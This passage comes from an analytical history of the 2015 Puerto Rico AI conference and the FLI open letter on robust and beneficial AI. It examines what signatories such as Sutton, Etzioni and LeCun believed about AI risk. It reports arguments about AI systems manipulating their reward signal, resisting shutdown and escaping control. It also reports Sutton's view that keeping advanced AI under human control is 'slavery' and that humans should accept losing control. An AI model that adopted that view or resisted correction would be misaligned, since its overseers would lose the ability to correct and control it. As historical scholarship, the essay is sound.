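The selection could also have worked in the other direction. A researcher who feared being associated with the subject may have stayed at home, and the organizers did not invite only sympathizers. But the opinions of people who did not attend suggest that the first effect was stronger. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's main AI laboratory, down the street from Tegmark's office, is in neither list of names. When a Washington Post reporter asked whether she worried about the singularity, she replied that "it rarely comes up". The same article reported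 that most full-time AI researchers considered fears like Tegmark's premature.

### Sutton, Selman and Poggio

The best record of what an established AI researcher told the meeting is a set of slides by Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who co-wrote a leading textbook on reinforcement learning. In his overview talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, he gave a 25% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it never would. He advised the audience to take the possibility into account in their career plans. He thought that if humanity did not destroy itself first, economic incentives would push towards machines more capable than people, and nobody would be able to forbid or control the process.

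Sutton called sharing power "the hard problem". He argued that machines forced to work for people against their will would be slaves, and that "if we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries". He said many people in the room were trying to make slavery work, apparently meaning those who hoped to keep advanced AI under human control. He expected AIs to both cooperate and compete with people, and recommended social, legal and political arrangements for living with them. He thought humans would inevitably become less important, and should start by losing their sense of entitlement.

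On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander listed Sutton among the researchers who had raised the alarm. He quoted Sutton as saying that the AIs "will not be under our control", but the slide reads "will not all be under our control", a weaker claim. More importantly, Sutton expected people to lose much of their control and objected mainly to resisting it. Someone who regards permanent loss of control as a catastrophe could reasonably find his talk alarming, though Sutton did not present it as a warning of catastrophe. None of the four explanations for signing the letter fits him well. His talk also shows that belief in powerful AI within a few decades, which some people treat as a sign of worry, can go with a quite different attitude.

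Even Sutton underestimated some of the coming progress. On one slide, he extended a steady trend in computer Go and projected that a program would be world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. If optimists about AI progress could be surprised within 15 months, their colleagues had good reason to change their minds after the meeting.

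Selman spoke in the superintelligence session in San Juan, but it did not persuade him. Later that month he argued to Popular Science that people who had worked in AI for 20 or 30 years understood complexity better than newcomers did. Many problems become exponentially harder as they grow, he said, so enormous extra computing power may produce only a little progress, and a machine that improves itself could get stuck in the same way. He would not rule out superintelligence, but thought "a few people" should work on the question, and compared them to physicists calculating the effects of some cosmic disaster. His more immediate worry was that a mortgage company's software might look too deeply into an applicant's data.

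Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher who attended, doubted that machines were close to understanding anything. In October 2014 he had predicted that computers would need at least 20 years to learn to describe the content of an image, and a month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he dismissed the captions as automatic associations between objects and words, but acknowledged that he would be wrong if human intelligence was the same thing. Tom Mitchell, who had been on the AAAI panel and spoke in San Juan about human-level AI, told the magazine that he no longer saw the "gaping holes" in what researchers knew that he had seen 25 years earlier. Both men were discussing how close the technology was, so their remarks don't show whether they feared it. A survey taken at the meeting, which the article also mentions,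 is limited in the same way because it was about how long human-level AI would take.

### Reports of private worry

Russell's remark about what senior colleagues were privately thinking is the strongest claim of hidden concern. Alexander's May 2015 post introduces it as something Russell wrote but gives no occasion or date. The remark does not appear in Quanta's interview. Its wording doesn't mention San Juan, so it may describe conversations there, elsewhere, or both.

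If Russell meant the people in San Juan, two or three of the 18 established researchers would have been enough to make his remark true. People can also take an issue seriously without expecting a disaster. David McAllester, who led the AAAI panel's group on control, told The New Yorker that he was uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty that people were safe for 50 years. Someone could share that discomfort and still think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

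Later in 2015, Russell told The New Yorker that he had been talking to "quite a few contemporaries", and that nearly all of them saw progress they had not expected. He mentioned a video of a four-legged robot that quickly regains its balance after one of its designers tries to kick it over. If these were the same colleagues who were worried, much of their worry was probably new.

Russell was also trying to persuade the people whose opinions he was reporting. He told AI researchers about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A colleague who heard the story and agreed that AI deserved serious thought may have been admitting an old worry, conceding a good point, or being polite to the co-author of the field's standard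 textbook. But a worried researcher would be more likely to confide in Russell than in a skeptic, so he was unusually well placed to hear about any unspoken concern.

Tegmark's recollections are mostly about the mood. "These are not people who are usually in the same room," he told The New Yorker, adding that somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. By the time Bostrom's session started, he said, people were ready to listen to each other. If the advice was more than a joke, people who knew both groups expected real disagreement, which would be surprising if the AI researchers had already privately agreed with Bostrom. Their readiness to listen after a day and a half of talks and beach discussions was a small change in attitude.

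Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI and helped organize the meeting, remembered it eight years later as positive and collegial, and he did not mention any hidden worry. In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (Brustein, 2023), he said that "what there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another". However, Russell's slides had already described an arms race in the industry, and Google had bought DeepMind a year before the meeting. Aguirre had just helped write FLI's 2023 call for a pause, which blamed competition between laboratories, and that may have sharpened the contrast in his memory.

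Russell, Tegmark and Aguirre helped organize the meeting and wanted the field to take AI risk more seriously. They had reason to notice every sign of agreement, and they would have looked less successful if they had reported that attendees left unpersuaded. This doesn't make their accounts false, but the most skeptical account from an organizer, Selman's, also describes his own opinion in the most detail.

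The confidentiality rule prevents outsiders from settling the matter. FLI's page links to slides from 13 of the 17 scheduled talks, but there is no public transcript of the panel discussions or the conversations on the beach, where somebody might have admitted a worry. Outsiders cannot learn how many people spoke up, whether they had been worried for years or only since the conference began, or whether anyone challenged them. However, even FLI's strict version of the rule allowed participants to publish their own words. Sutton and Selman both did, and neither described a fear that he had been hiding.

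## The open letter of January 2015 and who signed it

FLI's confidentiality rule covered the conversations in San Juan but not the letter, so anyone can check what its signatories agreed to. A participant noted on a Future of Humanity Institute page that FLI circulated the text at the conference. FLI published it on 11 January 2015, six days after the meeting ended. The letter has four paragraphs and a little over 400 words.

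### The four paragraphs

The letter's first paragraph is a short history of AI. It says that for about 20 years, researchers have mostly tried to build agents, meaning systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them. They have borrowed ideas from statistics and economics, and have had successes in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and several other tasks. Most AI researchers would have accepted this description.

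In the second paragraph, the signatories state that AI research "is progressing steadily" and that its impact on society will probably increase. They expect huge benefits, perhaps even the end of disease and poverty. The only hint of danger is that researchers should find out how to get these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", with no example of a pitfall. The paragraph also includes Russell's point about the value of small improvements, but the arms race in his slides became "a virtuous cycle" in the letter.

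In the third paragraph, the signatories recommend more research to ensure that AI systems are robust and beneficial, which they explain as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They cite the AAAI panel as an earlier project with the same motive. They call such work a significant expansion of a field that has mostly built techniques without regard to their purpose. This is the letter's most substantial claim, because it makes the effects of AI part of an AI researcher's job. Someone who thought engineers should build tools and let society decide how to use them had a reason not to sign.

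The last paragraph adds that this research is "both important and timely" and that people can start on it today. A researcher who thought it far too early for such work would have disagreed, but one who expected driverless cars within a few years could easily agree.

The letter does not mention superintelligence, human-level AI, an intelligence explosion, extinction or the loss of human control. The closest it comes is "increasingly capable AI systems", which could describe better translation software as well as machines smarter than any human. People who expected AI to destroy humanity within 20 years and people who worried only about unfair loan decisions could both have signed it. Judging by the text alone, agreement with the letter's limited claims is enough to explain any signature.

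### The research priorities document

The letter refers to an attached document by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, who held a fellowship on machine superintelligence at the Future of Humanity Institute. The Future of Life Institute version, last updated on 23 January, has eight pages of text, about half on short-term research and about a third on long-term research.

Some of the short-term topics have little to do with the design of AI. The three authors ask which jobs machines will take over first, how societies can support people who lose theirs, who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and whether anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. The rest concern robustness, which they divide into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification. Validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification doesn't also do something unwanted.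 Security means protecting the system from tampering, and control means being able to correct it once it is running.

The long-term part covers the same four problems for systems that would learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Researchers had already completed a mathematical proof about seL4, the core of an operating system, and the short-term aim for verification is to extend such proofs to systems that learn. The long-term difficulty is verifying a machine that rewrites itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself, so a machine cannot simply use its own rules of proof to certify a successor that reasons in the same way.

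"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates validity with an example from Russell's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again and again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. For very capable machines, the paper argues, probably no one could write down everything people want. Even a complete copy of the law would not be enough, since lawmakers rely on people to interpret it flexibly. The paper also argues that training the machine with rewards would be unsafe, because a sophisticated system would be likely to manipulate its own reward signal.

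Security in the short term means keeping hackers out. In the long term it may also mean building a "container" around an AI system to protect the world from it. Control begins with practical questions, such as how an automated car should return control to its driver. The long-term problem, which Omohundro and Bostrom had described, is a machine that resists being switched off and gathers resources. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark recommend research on systems without these tendencies.

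"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the letter, defends long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. A homeowner who thinks the chance of a fire next year is one in a thousand will still pay to insure the house. In the same way, the paper argues, the probability of machines that surpass people only has to be non-negligible to justify a modest investment in research, and few researchers would confidently call it negligible. A reader can accept this argument and still expect everything to go well.

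*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* discusses the intelligence explosion last, in about half a page of mostly quotations. It calls research on the subject "potentially valuable" and attributes that opinion to other projects. It then quotes the AAAI panel's skeptical conclusion and the questions about loss of control from Horvitz's Stanford memo. The document mentions a threat to humanity as a whole only in Horvitz's words, that such systems "would threaten humanity". But the pages on control contain several steps of Bostrom's argument, so a researcher who read the whole document would have seen the case for worry, though not its conclusion.

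### Whether a signature covered the document

Taken literally, the letter commits its signatories to some approval of the document. They state that the document gives "many examples" of research that can help to make AI beneficial, and one of the examples is research on superintelligence. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark read the signatures as approval. In the Future of Life Institute article printed in the winter 2015 issue of AAAI's journal, AI Magazine, they wrote that the letter had collected nearly 7,000 signatures "in support of the research priorities outlined here".

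A problem with this reading is that the first signatories cannot have read the version that survives from January, because the document was still being revised 12 days after FLI released the letter. The passage on losing control was probably there from the start, though. On 12 January the news agency AFP reported, in *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), that signatories wanted research on AI systems that no longer follow human wishes, which closely matches Horvitz's wording.

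Nobody knows how many signatories opened the research priorities document attached to the letter. Even people who wrote about them confused the two texts. AFP reported that the letter discussed killer robots, driverless cars and loss of control, but of these the letter mentions only autonomous vehicles, as a success. The University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) presented the letter's last sentence as the document's conclusion.

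Even a signatory who read every page of the document endorsed less than it might seem, since a person can support research on whether an intelligence explosion is possible while thinking only that the question is worth asking. Selman, who gave feedback on the document, thought the question deserved a few people's time. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Australia and an early signatory, described the document to the public in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*. His example of a long-term priority was verifying the formal properties of AI systems, and he did not mention superintelligence in that summary. But a signature from someone who had read the document is some evidence that she did not find the topic ridiculous, since she might otherwise not have wanted her name on a letter that pointed to it.

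### From 70 signatures to 11,251

The number of signatories rose quickly, from just over 70 on 11 January, as reported by CSER, to hundreds the next day, as reported by AFP. CIO's undated article *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported more than 1,000. It probably appeared within days, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed CIO among the press coverage in its release notice, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). AI Magazine reported nearly 7,000 later in the year. The text on FLI's page gives more than 8,000, but the counter shows 11,251, presumably because nobody updated the text.

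At least 4,000 of these people therefore signed after the magazine went to press. The people who signed by 11 January, whose names gave the letter its authority, make up well under 1% of the total.

The page also gives the publication date as 28 October 2015, more than nine months too late. CSER's notice and FLI's own notice are both dated 11 January. FLI's page about the Puerto Rico conference is also dated October, so these dates probably record when FLI moved its old material to a new website. Anyone who relied on the page would think that the letter came out long after Musk's donation and most of the year's press coverage, and that its first signatories had months of public debate to react to, when they had almost none.

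Anyone could sign the letter, and signatories described their own occupations. According to the editor's note above the Future of Life Institute letter in AI Magazine, they included journalists, teachers, artists, filmmakers and health-care workers as well as computer scientists and many AAAI Fellows. The number of signatures is therefore not a count of AI researchers.

Beyond its routine checks, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) marks some signatures as verified. It says this means that its staff have been in direct contact with the person or have found a public statement of support online. This is a good way to confirm that a famous name is genuine, but it doesn't test whether an unknown signatory who claims to be an AI researcher is one. FLI is also describing its current practice, which may be stricter than its checks in January 2015.

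### Signatories and participants

AI Magazine printed the names of 112 of the earliest signatories. Of these, 67 appear in the conference booklet or in the caption of the group photograph, and the other 45 appear in neither.

Besides LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, the 45 include Horvitz, Norvig and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The absence of the first three from San Juan matters because people often cite their names to show how much the field's leaders cared about risk. The conversations there did not prompt them to voice a concern they had kept private. They may have heard about the letter from attendees such as Ilya Sutskever, who had been Hinton's doctoral student and worked with him at Google.

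The list of signatories is poor evidence of the order in which people signed. According to the editor's note, the names appear in that order, which would make LeCun, Hinton and Bengio the 11th, 12th and 13th to sign. But somebody probably sorted the names, because five MIRI researchers are listed together, as are four from the Future of Humanity Institute, and Tegmark, who helped write the document, is only 100th.

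The conference participants are especially useful because outsiders know roughly how many of them had the chance to sign. Of the 77 people with biographies in the Future of Life Institute booklet, 65 (84%) are among the early signatories. The other 12 include Sutton, the economists Robin Hanson and Andrew McAfee, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. Sutton had criticized attempts to keep advanced machines under human control, so he may have declined. He and the others may also have signed later or not bothered to sign.

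Fifty-five of the 77 did not work on extreme risk. Even if all 12 people who did not sign early were in this group, 43 of the 55 did. Suppose, for illustration, that 18 of the 55, about a third, were worried about extreme risk and that all 18 signed early. Then at least 25 of the 37 unworried people also signed early.

Share of unworried participants who signed: (43 − 18) / (55 − 18) = 25/37, or about 68%.

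A worried participant would then have been only about one and a half times as likely to sign as an unworried one, which makes a signature weak evidence of worry. The calculation depends on a guess about how many were worried, and people who had just spent a weekend together may have signed more readily than people who got the link by email. Still, if unworried participants had usually refused to sign, many more of the 55 would be missing from the list.

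The 45 other signatories were not influenced by that weekend, but they are not a neutral sample either. Some, such as Hawking, Martin Rees, Steve Omohundro and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, were already known for warning about AI or working on its dangers. Three others were colleagues of DeepMind's founders. Most of the rest were established AI researchers, and the letter does not show what they thought about extreme risk.

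### What it cost to sign, and to refuse

Signing had little downside, and employers could even be proud of it. The University of Washington published a notice with photographs of its two faculty members who had signed alongside Hawking and Musk. They were Daniel Weld, a computer science professor, and Ryan Calo, a law professor who had spoken in San Juan.

Signing carried some risk of criticism. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark reported in AI Magazine that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", which they vigorously denied. In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, head of the technology think tank ITIF, described the concern for safe AI as "Luddite-induced paranoia", a remark Russell and Tegmark (2015) complained about in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. But Atkinson was not a colleague or boss of AI researchers, and more than 1,000 people had signed long before his remarks.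 He also aimed them at people who promoted the agenda, so an ordinary signatory could ignore them.

Refusing to sign became harder to justify as the list grew. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, and Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI, signed early. So did the chair of the European Coordinating Committee for AI and the editors of a leading AI journal and of the Communications of the ACM, a major computer science magazine. The letter now looked like the field's official position. A researcher whom Russell or Dietterich personally asked to sign would have had to explain which sentence she disagreed with, and the letter contained few sentences she could easily dispute.

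Most researchers, however, could safely ignore the letter, because nobody kept a list of those who did. Andrew Ng and MIT's Daniela Rus are missing from both published lists of notable signatories. They may have signed later or never seen the letter, but leading researchers evidently did not need to be on those lists. Senior people with personal ties to the organizers probably felt the most pressure to sign, and their names later impressed everyone else.

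The famous signatures showed a secretly worried researcher that the heads of her profession approved of safety research, but not whether any of them shared her fear of extreme risk, since the letter stated no such fear. Her own signature likewise did not reveal her fear to others. A whole department could have signed while each worried member still believed that she was the only one.

### The headlines

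Many readers learned about the letter from headlines that made it sound like a warning of doom. In CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, Statt (2015) wrote that experts were working to "stave off the worst" before machines became smarter than people, and described the letter as a pledge to keep AI from growing beyond humanity's control. The letter contains no pledge, and the word "control" appears only in the name of an engineering discipline, control theory.

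Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* described the proposal as an attempt to avoid creating mechanized "Horsemen of the Apocalypse". CIO's headline cited concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", but the article was mostly about weapons, privacy and software verification. AFP's coverage was calmer and quoted the letter's sentences on disease and poverty.

These headlines dismayed some of the people behind the letter. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, told Popular Science that the letter was meant to show AI researchers as "a community of responsible people", and Selman said it was also meant partly to calm the public. The magazine called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused journalists of lying about it. Yet FLI listed CNET and CIO among its sample coverage without correction.

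Journalists had some grounds for their interpretation. FLI, which published the letter, existed to prevent threats to human survival, Hawking and Musk had both said that AI might be such a threat, and the attached document discussed superintelligence. Even Walsh, who thought that dangerous AI was still some way off, presented the letter as a response to their warnings. Popular Science soon updated its article after Musk, announcing his donation, spoke of scenarios in which civilization would not recover. The writer conceded that he had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

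The coverage changed what later signatures might mean. A researcher who signed after 12 January had probably seen that newspapers would describe her as alarmed, and either did not mind or trusted people to read the letter itself. Her signature is therefore slightly better evidence of concern than it would have been a week earlier. But the coverage may also have drawn signatures from people outside the field who feared a machine takeover and took the letter to be a warning about it. And a researcher who saw only the headlines could have concluded that LeCun and Hinton were frightened, and become more worried because of an opinion that neither had expressed in the letter.

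## What signatories said and did, 2014 to 2016

LeCun had publicly stated his opinion of AI risk months before he signed the letter, so a reader who concluded from the headlines that he was frightened could have checked. Several other well-known signatories had also stated their views publicly. Statements from before January 2015 are especially useful because nobody made them to justify a signature. Later statements help show whether the signatories changed their minds.

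### Oren Etzioni, 1994 to 2016

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had dismissed fears of AI only a few weeks before he signed the letter, but he had called for safer machines two decades earlier. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) issued what they called "a call to arms". They argued that before anyone released autonomous agents into the world, researchers needed a credible way to stop the agents from harming people. The title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being.

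Their examples were more ordinary than Asimov's, and involved machines that carried out instructions in ways their users did not want. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software robot, or "softbot", told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of rules for such agents. A "dont-disturb" rule protects a condition at every moment, while a "restore" rule only requires the agent to restore that condition by the time it finishes. Let C be the condition, W0 the state of the world before the agent acts, Wj the state after its j-th action and Wn the final state.

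dont-disturb(C): every instance of C that is true in W0 is also true in Wj, for every j from 1 to n.

restore(C): every instance of C that is true in W0 is also true in Wn, unless the user's goal requires it to be false.

The agent does not have to repair problems that existed before it started, since both rules cover only what was true in W0. For the softbot, C could be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Before the agent adds a deletion to its plan, it checks whether the deletion would break the rule. If the file has no copy, the agent can back it up first or look for another way to free the space. If neither works, it should disobey the user, because dont-disturb rules override orders. Restore rules don't override orders, so an agent may leave a mess if it can't do the job tidily.

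The method assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about its surroundings, that nothing else changed them, and that its own actions had predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni offered it only to illustrate the technical problems, and ended with a long list of open questions. They also saw a practical reason to work on these problems, because society would reject autonomous agents that nobody could make safe.

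By December 2014, Etzioni was mainly worried that people would fear AI too much. In an article excerpted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argued that the popular vision of dangerous AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared an AI starting to pursue its own purposes to a calculator making its own calculations. He noted that programs could not yet pass a fourth-grade science test, and warned that constraining AI out of fear could prevent advances that would save lives. The remark about science tests was outdated by 2019, when a program from his own institute correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade exam.

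His argument about autonomy drew objections on LessWrong, a forum where many people took extreme risk seriously. In the comments on SeekingEternity's *[link] Etzioni* (2014), one reader wrote that a single sloppily worded task, such as making the trains run on time, could lead a general problem solver to try to exterminate humanity. Another argued that the goals people give a machine are enough to make it dangerous, even if it never invents ultimate goals of its own. A third was inclined to agree that general intelligence brings autonomy with it, but partly defended Etzioni on the grounds that nobody had shown this rigorously enough to compel a skeptic to accept it.

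The softbot example partly supports Etzioni's critics. The softbot had no will of its own, and it did damage only because the order left something out. But a catastrophe would also require a machine too capable for people to stop, and Etzioni thought AI was at far too early a stage for that. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, made a similar distinction in the same discussion. He called the 1994 paper one of the most widely read mainstream papers on the long-term challenges of AI safety, but noted that it wasn't about superintelligence.

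About a month after the article, Etzioni was among the first people to sign the open letter. This did not contradict his views, because the letter asked for AI systems that "do what we want them to do", as he had in 1994. Narrow agreement fits him well. Shallow endorsement is less plausible, since he had thought about the subject long before he received the letter. Latent concern would mean that he had publicly ridiculed a fear he privately held. He had a motive to reassure people, because his institute's purpose was to develop AI for its benefits, but nothing he is known to have said suggests that he was hiding a fear.

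Etzioni's signature did not mark a change of mind either. In 2016 he told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the Go program AlphaGo was "nothing more than a fancy calculator" that did not know it had won. Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* reported that he thought AI had a long way to go before people should worry about it. That autumn he argued in MIT Technology Review that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity, based on a small survey whose only question was when superintelligence would arrive.

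Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered in the survey that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Etzioni treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted this answer as evidence that Russell did not see a threat. Russell and Dafoe objected that by this logic people should also ignore climate change. They added that the danger comes from giving an objective to an optimizer more intelligent than the people who specified it, who may then be unable to undo the result. In their view, this doesn't require the machine to be conscious or malevolent.

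Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the arguments themselves, he wrote that "time will tell". Two of the letter's earliest signatories therefore disagreed about whether anyone should worry about superintelligence, though both thought it was decades away.

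In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy found it interesting that Etzioni, by then a skeptic, had been an early leader in AI safety. Both signed the 2015 letter, and Yampolskiy cites the open letters as proof of a broad consensus that people should devote the necessary resources to making AI safe and beneficial. Etzioni's signature is good evidence for that consensus. But Yampolskiy also describes skeptics as people who doubt the AI safety community's consensus on the risk from superintelligence, and compares denying AI risk to denying climate change. The letter is not evidence that its signatories shared that community's view of superintelligence, since Etzioni signed it and plainly did not share that view.

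### Yann LeCun, 2014 to 2016

LeCun gave more thought to precautions than Etzioni did in his articles, but he was no more alarmed. In a 2014 question session on Reddit, a user asked him whether the work on friendly AI led by Eliezer Yudkowsky was premature. LeCun answered that people were "very, very far" from building machines that could threaten humanity's existence. He said they had time to think about how to deal with the problem but had to take it very seriously, as they had with biotechnology and nuclear technology. When asked about his hopes and fears, he predicted that AI would arrive gradually and be no more disruptive than indoor plumbing, vaccines or air travel had been.

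In a January 2015 Popular Science article, LeCun said that most people who asked how a superintelligent machine might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers or even computer scientists. When asked to clarify his position, he said that an AI uprising, however improbable and distant, still called for some thought, precautions and guidelines. He wanted AI ethics panels like the bioethics panels that scientists had set up before genetic engineering came into wide use. His position is close to a paraphrase of the letter, which explains why he could sign it.

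LeCun was apparently still not worried after signing the letter. A month after it came out, he told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that what looks like exponential progress usually turns out to be the first part of an S-shaped curve, which levels off when it meets physical, economic or social limits. According to Slate Star Codex, he called the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it".

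By February 2016, LeCun sounded more dismissive. In a Facebook post that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, he called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and at least a few decades away. He wrote that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. He added, half-jokingly, that if somebody did build a malevolent general AI, people could build a specialized AI to destroy it. The specialized AI would win, he argued, because it could spend all its computing power on that task while its opponent was busy taking over the world.

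Muehlhauser, who had by then left MIRI, ignored the joke and said that he and Bostrom also thought any danger was probably decades away, so LeCun was not disagreeing with them about timing. He added that nobody he knew of was worried about malevolent AI, and that the worry was about machines with harmless-sounding goals that hurt people along the way. He quoted Russell's argument that a system that controls n variables, but whose objective depends on only k of them, where k is less than n, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible.

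Suppose a machine divides a factory's budget of 100 units between output, x, and safety, s, and its objective counts only output.

Maximize x, subject to x + s = 100: the solution is x = 100 and s = 0.

The machine cuts safety spending to zero only because whatever it spends on safety it can't spend on output. The designer could fix this by adding safety to the objective, but would then have to remember everything else people care about.

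This was a good reply to LeCun's remarks about malevolence, but Muehlhauser didn't answer the comparison with the car. LeCun used it to argue that engineers would have to make many mistakes at once, and that competent engineers notice when a machine has no brakes. The disagreement is partly about how many mistakes a disaster would take. In the factory example one omission is enough, but an inspector could walk in and stop the machine. A catastrophe would also require a machine that could resist correction or act too fast to be corrected. Bostrom argued that a very capable machine would have reason to prevent people from switching it off, while LeCun assumed that its designers would make sure it couldn't.

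LeCun's public record from 2014 to 2016 is consistent enough to rule out a change of mind around the time of the letter, and he still dismissed fears of extinction after 2022. He agreed only narrowly, by supporting precautions against a remote possibility. He may also have had a professional reason to avoid dramatic claims. In 2013 he wrote that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", meaning that research funding collapsed when the field failed to meet inflated expectations.

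This fear of hype may have kept some concern hidden, for reasons that have little to do with ridicule. A researcher might worry about powerful AI and still keep quiet, because saying so would advertise the technology's power or invite restrictions. Yampolskiy reports that some senior researchers got in touch about a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they were concerned about how it would affect the development and funding of AI research. Such pressure discourages both worried and unworried researchers from speaking, so it helps explain why some were silent but does not show how many of them were worried.

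### Two lists of researchers

Some signatories had shown concern well before 2015. Shane Legg wrote in his dissertation that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In a later interview he predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s, after which the risks would become practically important. Andrew Davison wrote on his web page that scientists and the general public should be discussing superhuman AI. The letter was therefore acceptable both to people who took extreme outcomes seriously, such as Legg and Davison, and to people who did not, such as Etzioni and LeCun.

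In May 2015, two bloggers tried to establish whether worried or unworried AI researchers were typical. Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer who had managed AI teams at Microsoft, published *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* on Marginal Revolution, quoting four unworried researchers: Etzioni, LeCun, Andrew Ng and Michael Littman. Scott Alexander answered with the Slate Star Codex post listing leading researchers who had warned about the risks, ten of whom were still alive.

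People on both lists signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The early signatories printed with it in AI Magazine include two of Naam's four researchers, Etzioni and LeCun, and five of the ten living people on Alexander's list: Russell, Legg, Davison, Steve Omohundro and Murray Shanahan. The other five, David McAllester, Hans Moravec, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, are not among them.

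Likelihood ratio of an early signature: (5/10) / (2/4) = 1.

A ratio of 1 means that knowing someone signed early does not help predict which list they were on. Fourteen people chosen by two bloggers are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, and some of the missing researchers may have signed later. But all fourteen people's opinions are on record, so the comparison does not depend on guesses about private beliefs.

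The lists also recorded views on different questions. Naam's researchers mostly denied that computers would spontaneously wake up. Ng said most people he talked to did not think they were on the path to machines with "sentience and consciousness". Littman worried about automated traders crashing the economy and power grids shutting down, but rejected "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us". Naam asked who would want a self-driving car that had its own opinions and might demand a raise. A researcher could agree with all of this and still accept Russell's argument, which requires only a capable machine with a badly chosen goal.

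Alexander's criteria were also broad because he included prominent researchers who had made strong statements about either extreme risk or a singularity in the near future, so some were listed for expecting powerful AI rather than fearing it. Moravec looked forward to robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs. Schmidhuber, who expected an intelligence explosion within a few decades, called Russell's concerns reasonable and suggested a remedy, a machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change serves its original goal. But he also expected other people to build such machines with different goals, which would then compete. Alexander's list refutes the claim that no real expert took superintelligence seriously, but counting everyone on it would overstate how many experts were worried.

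In the comments on Alexander's post, a reader objected that believers in superintelligence might be drawn to AI research, just as people who are optimistic about finding life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that critics could not dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant without ruling out all possible witnesses. Another reader answered that both groups might be unreliable, for different reasons. None of this helps explain the silent majority of researchers, who appeared on neither list.

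### Did skeptics and believers disagree?

Alexander also argued that the two sides differed less than the press suggested. In his view, skeptics kept making two points, that human-level AI was far away with no obvious path to it and that banning AI research would be foolish. He and the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with both. Believers wanted some bright people to start on the problem without panic or bans, and he thought skeptics wanted the same. He quoted LeCun's call for precautions and a radio interview in which Eric Horvitz admitted to "mixed feelings" about the singularity and said that even a small chance of such scenarios justified preparing for them.

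Several skeptics supported precautionary research, and the open letter is evidence of this. LeCun and Horvitz signed it alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky because it recommended something all four wanted.

But people who agreed to start some research could still disagree widely about how much to do. Russell wrote that control and safety would inevitably become "central to AI" as the field matured, much as containment is central to nuclear fusion research. Selman, by contrast, wanted a few people to study superintelligence.

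Alexander acknowledged a serious disagreement about urgency. If progress past human level is gradual, people can deal with problems as they appear. If it is very sudden (a "hard takeoff"), they need solutions beforehand. He complained that he had seen less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers with opinions understood this possibility or the technical work on it. His complaint also weakens the case for latent concern, because researchers who had not thought much about a hard takeoff could hardly have been hiding a fear of it. They could still have had other fears about AI.

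### The One Hundred Year Study

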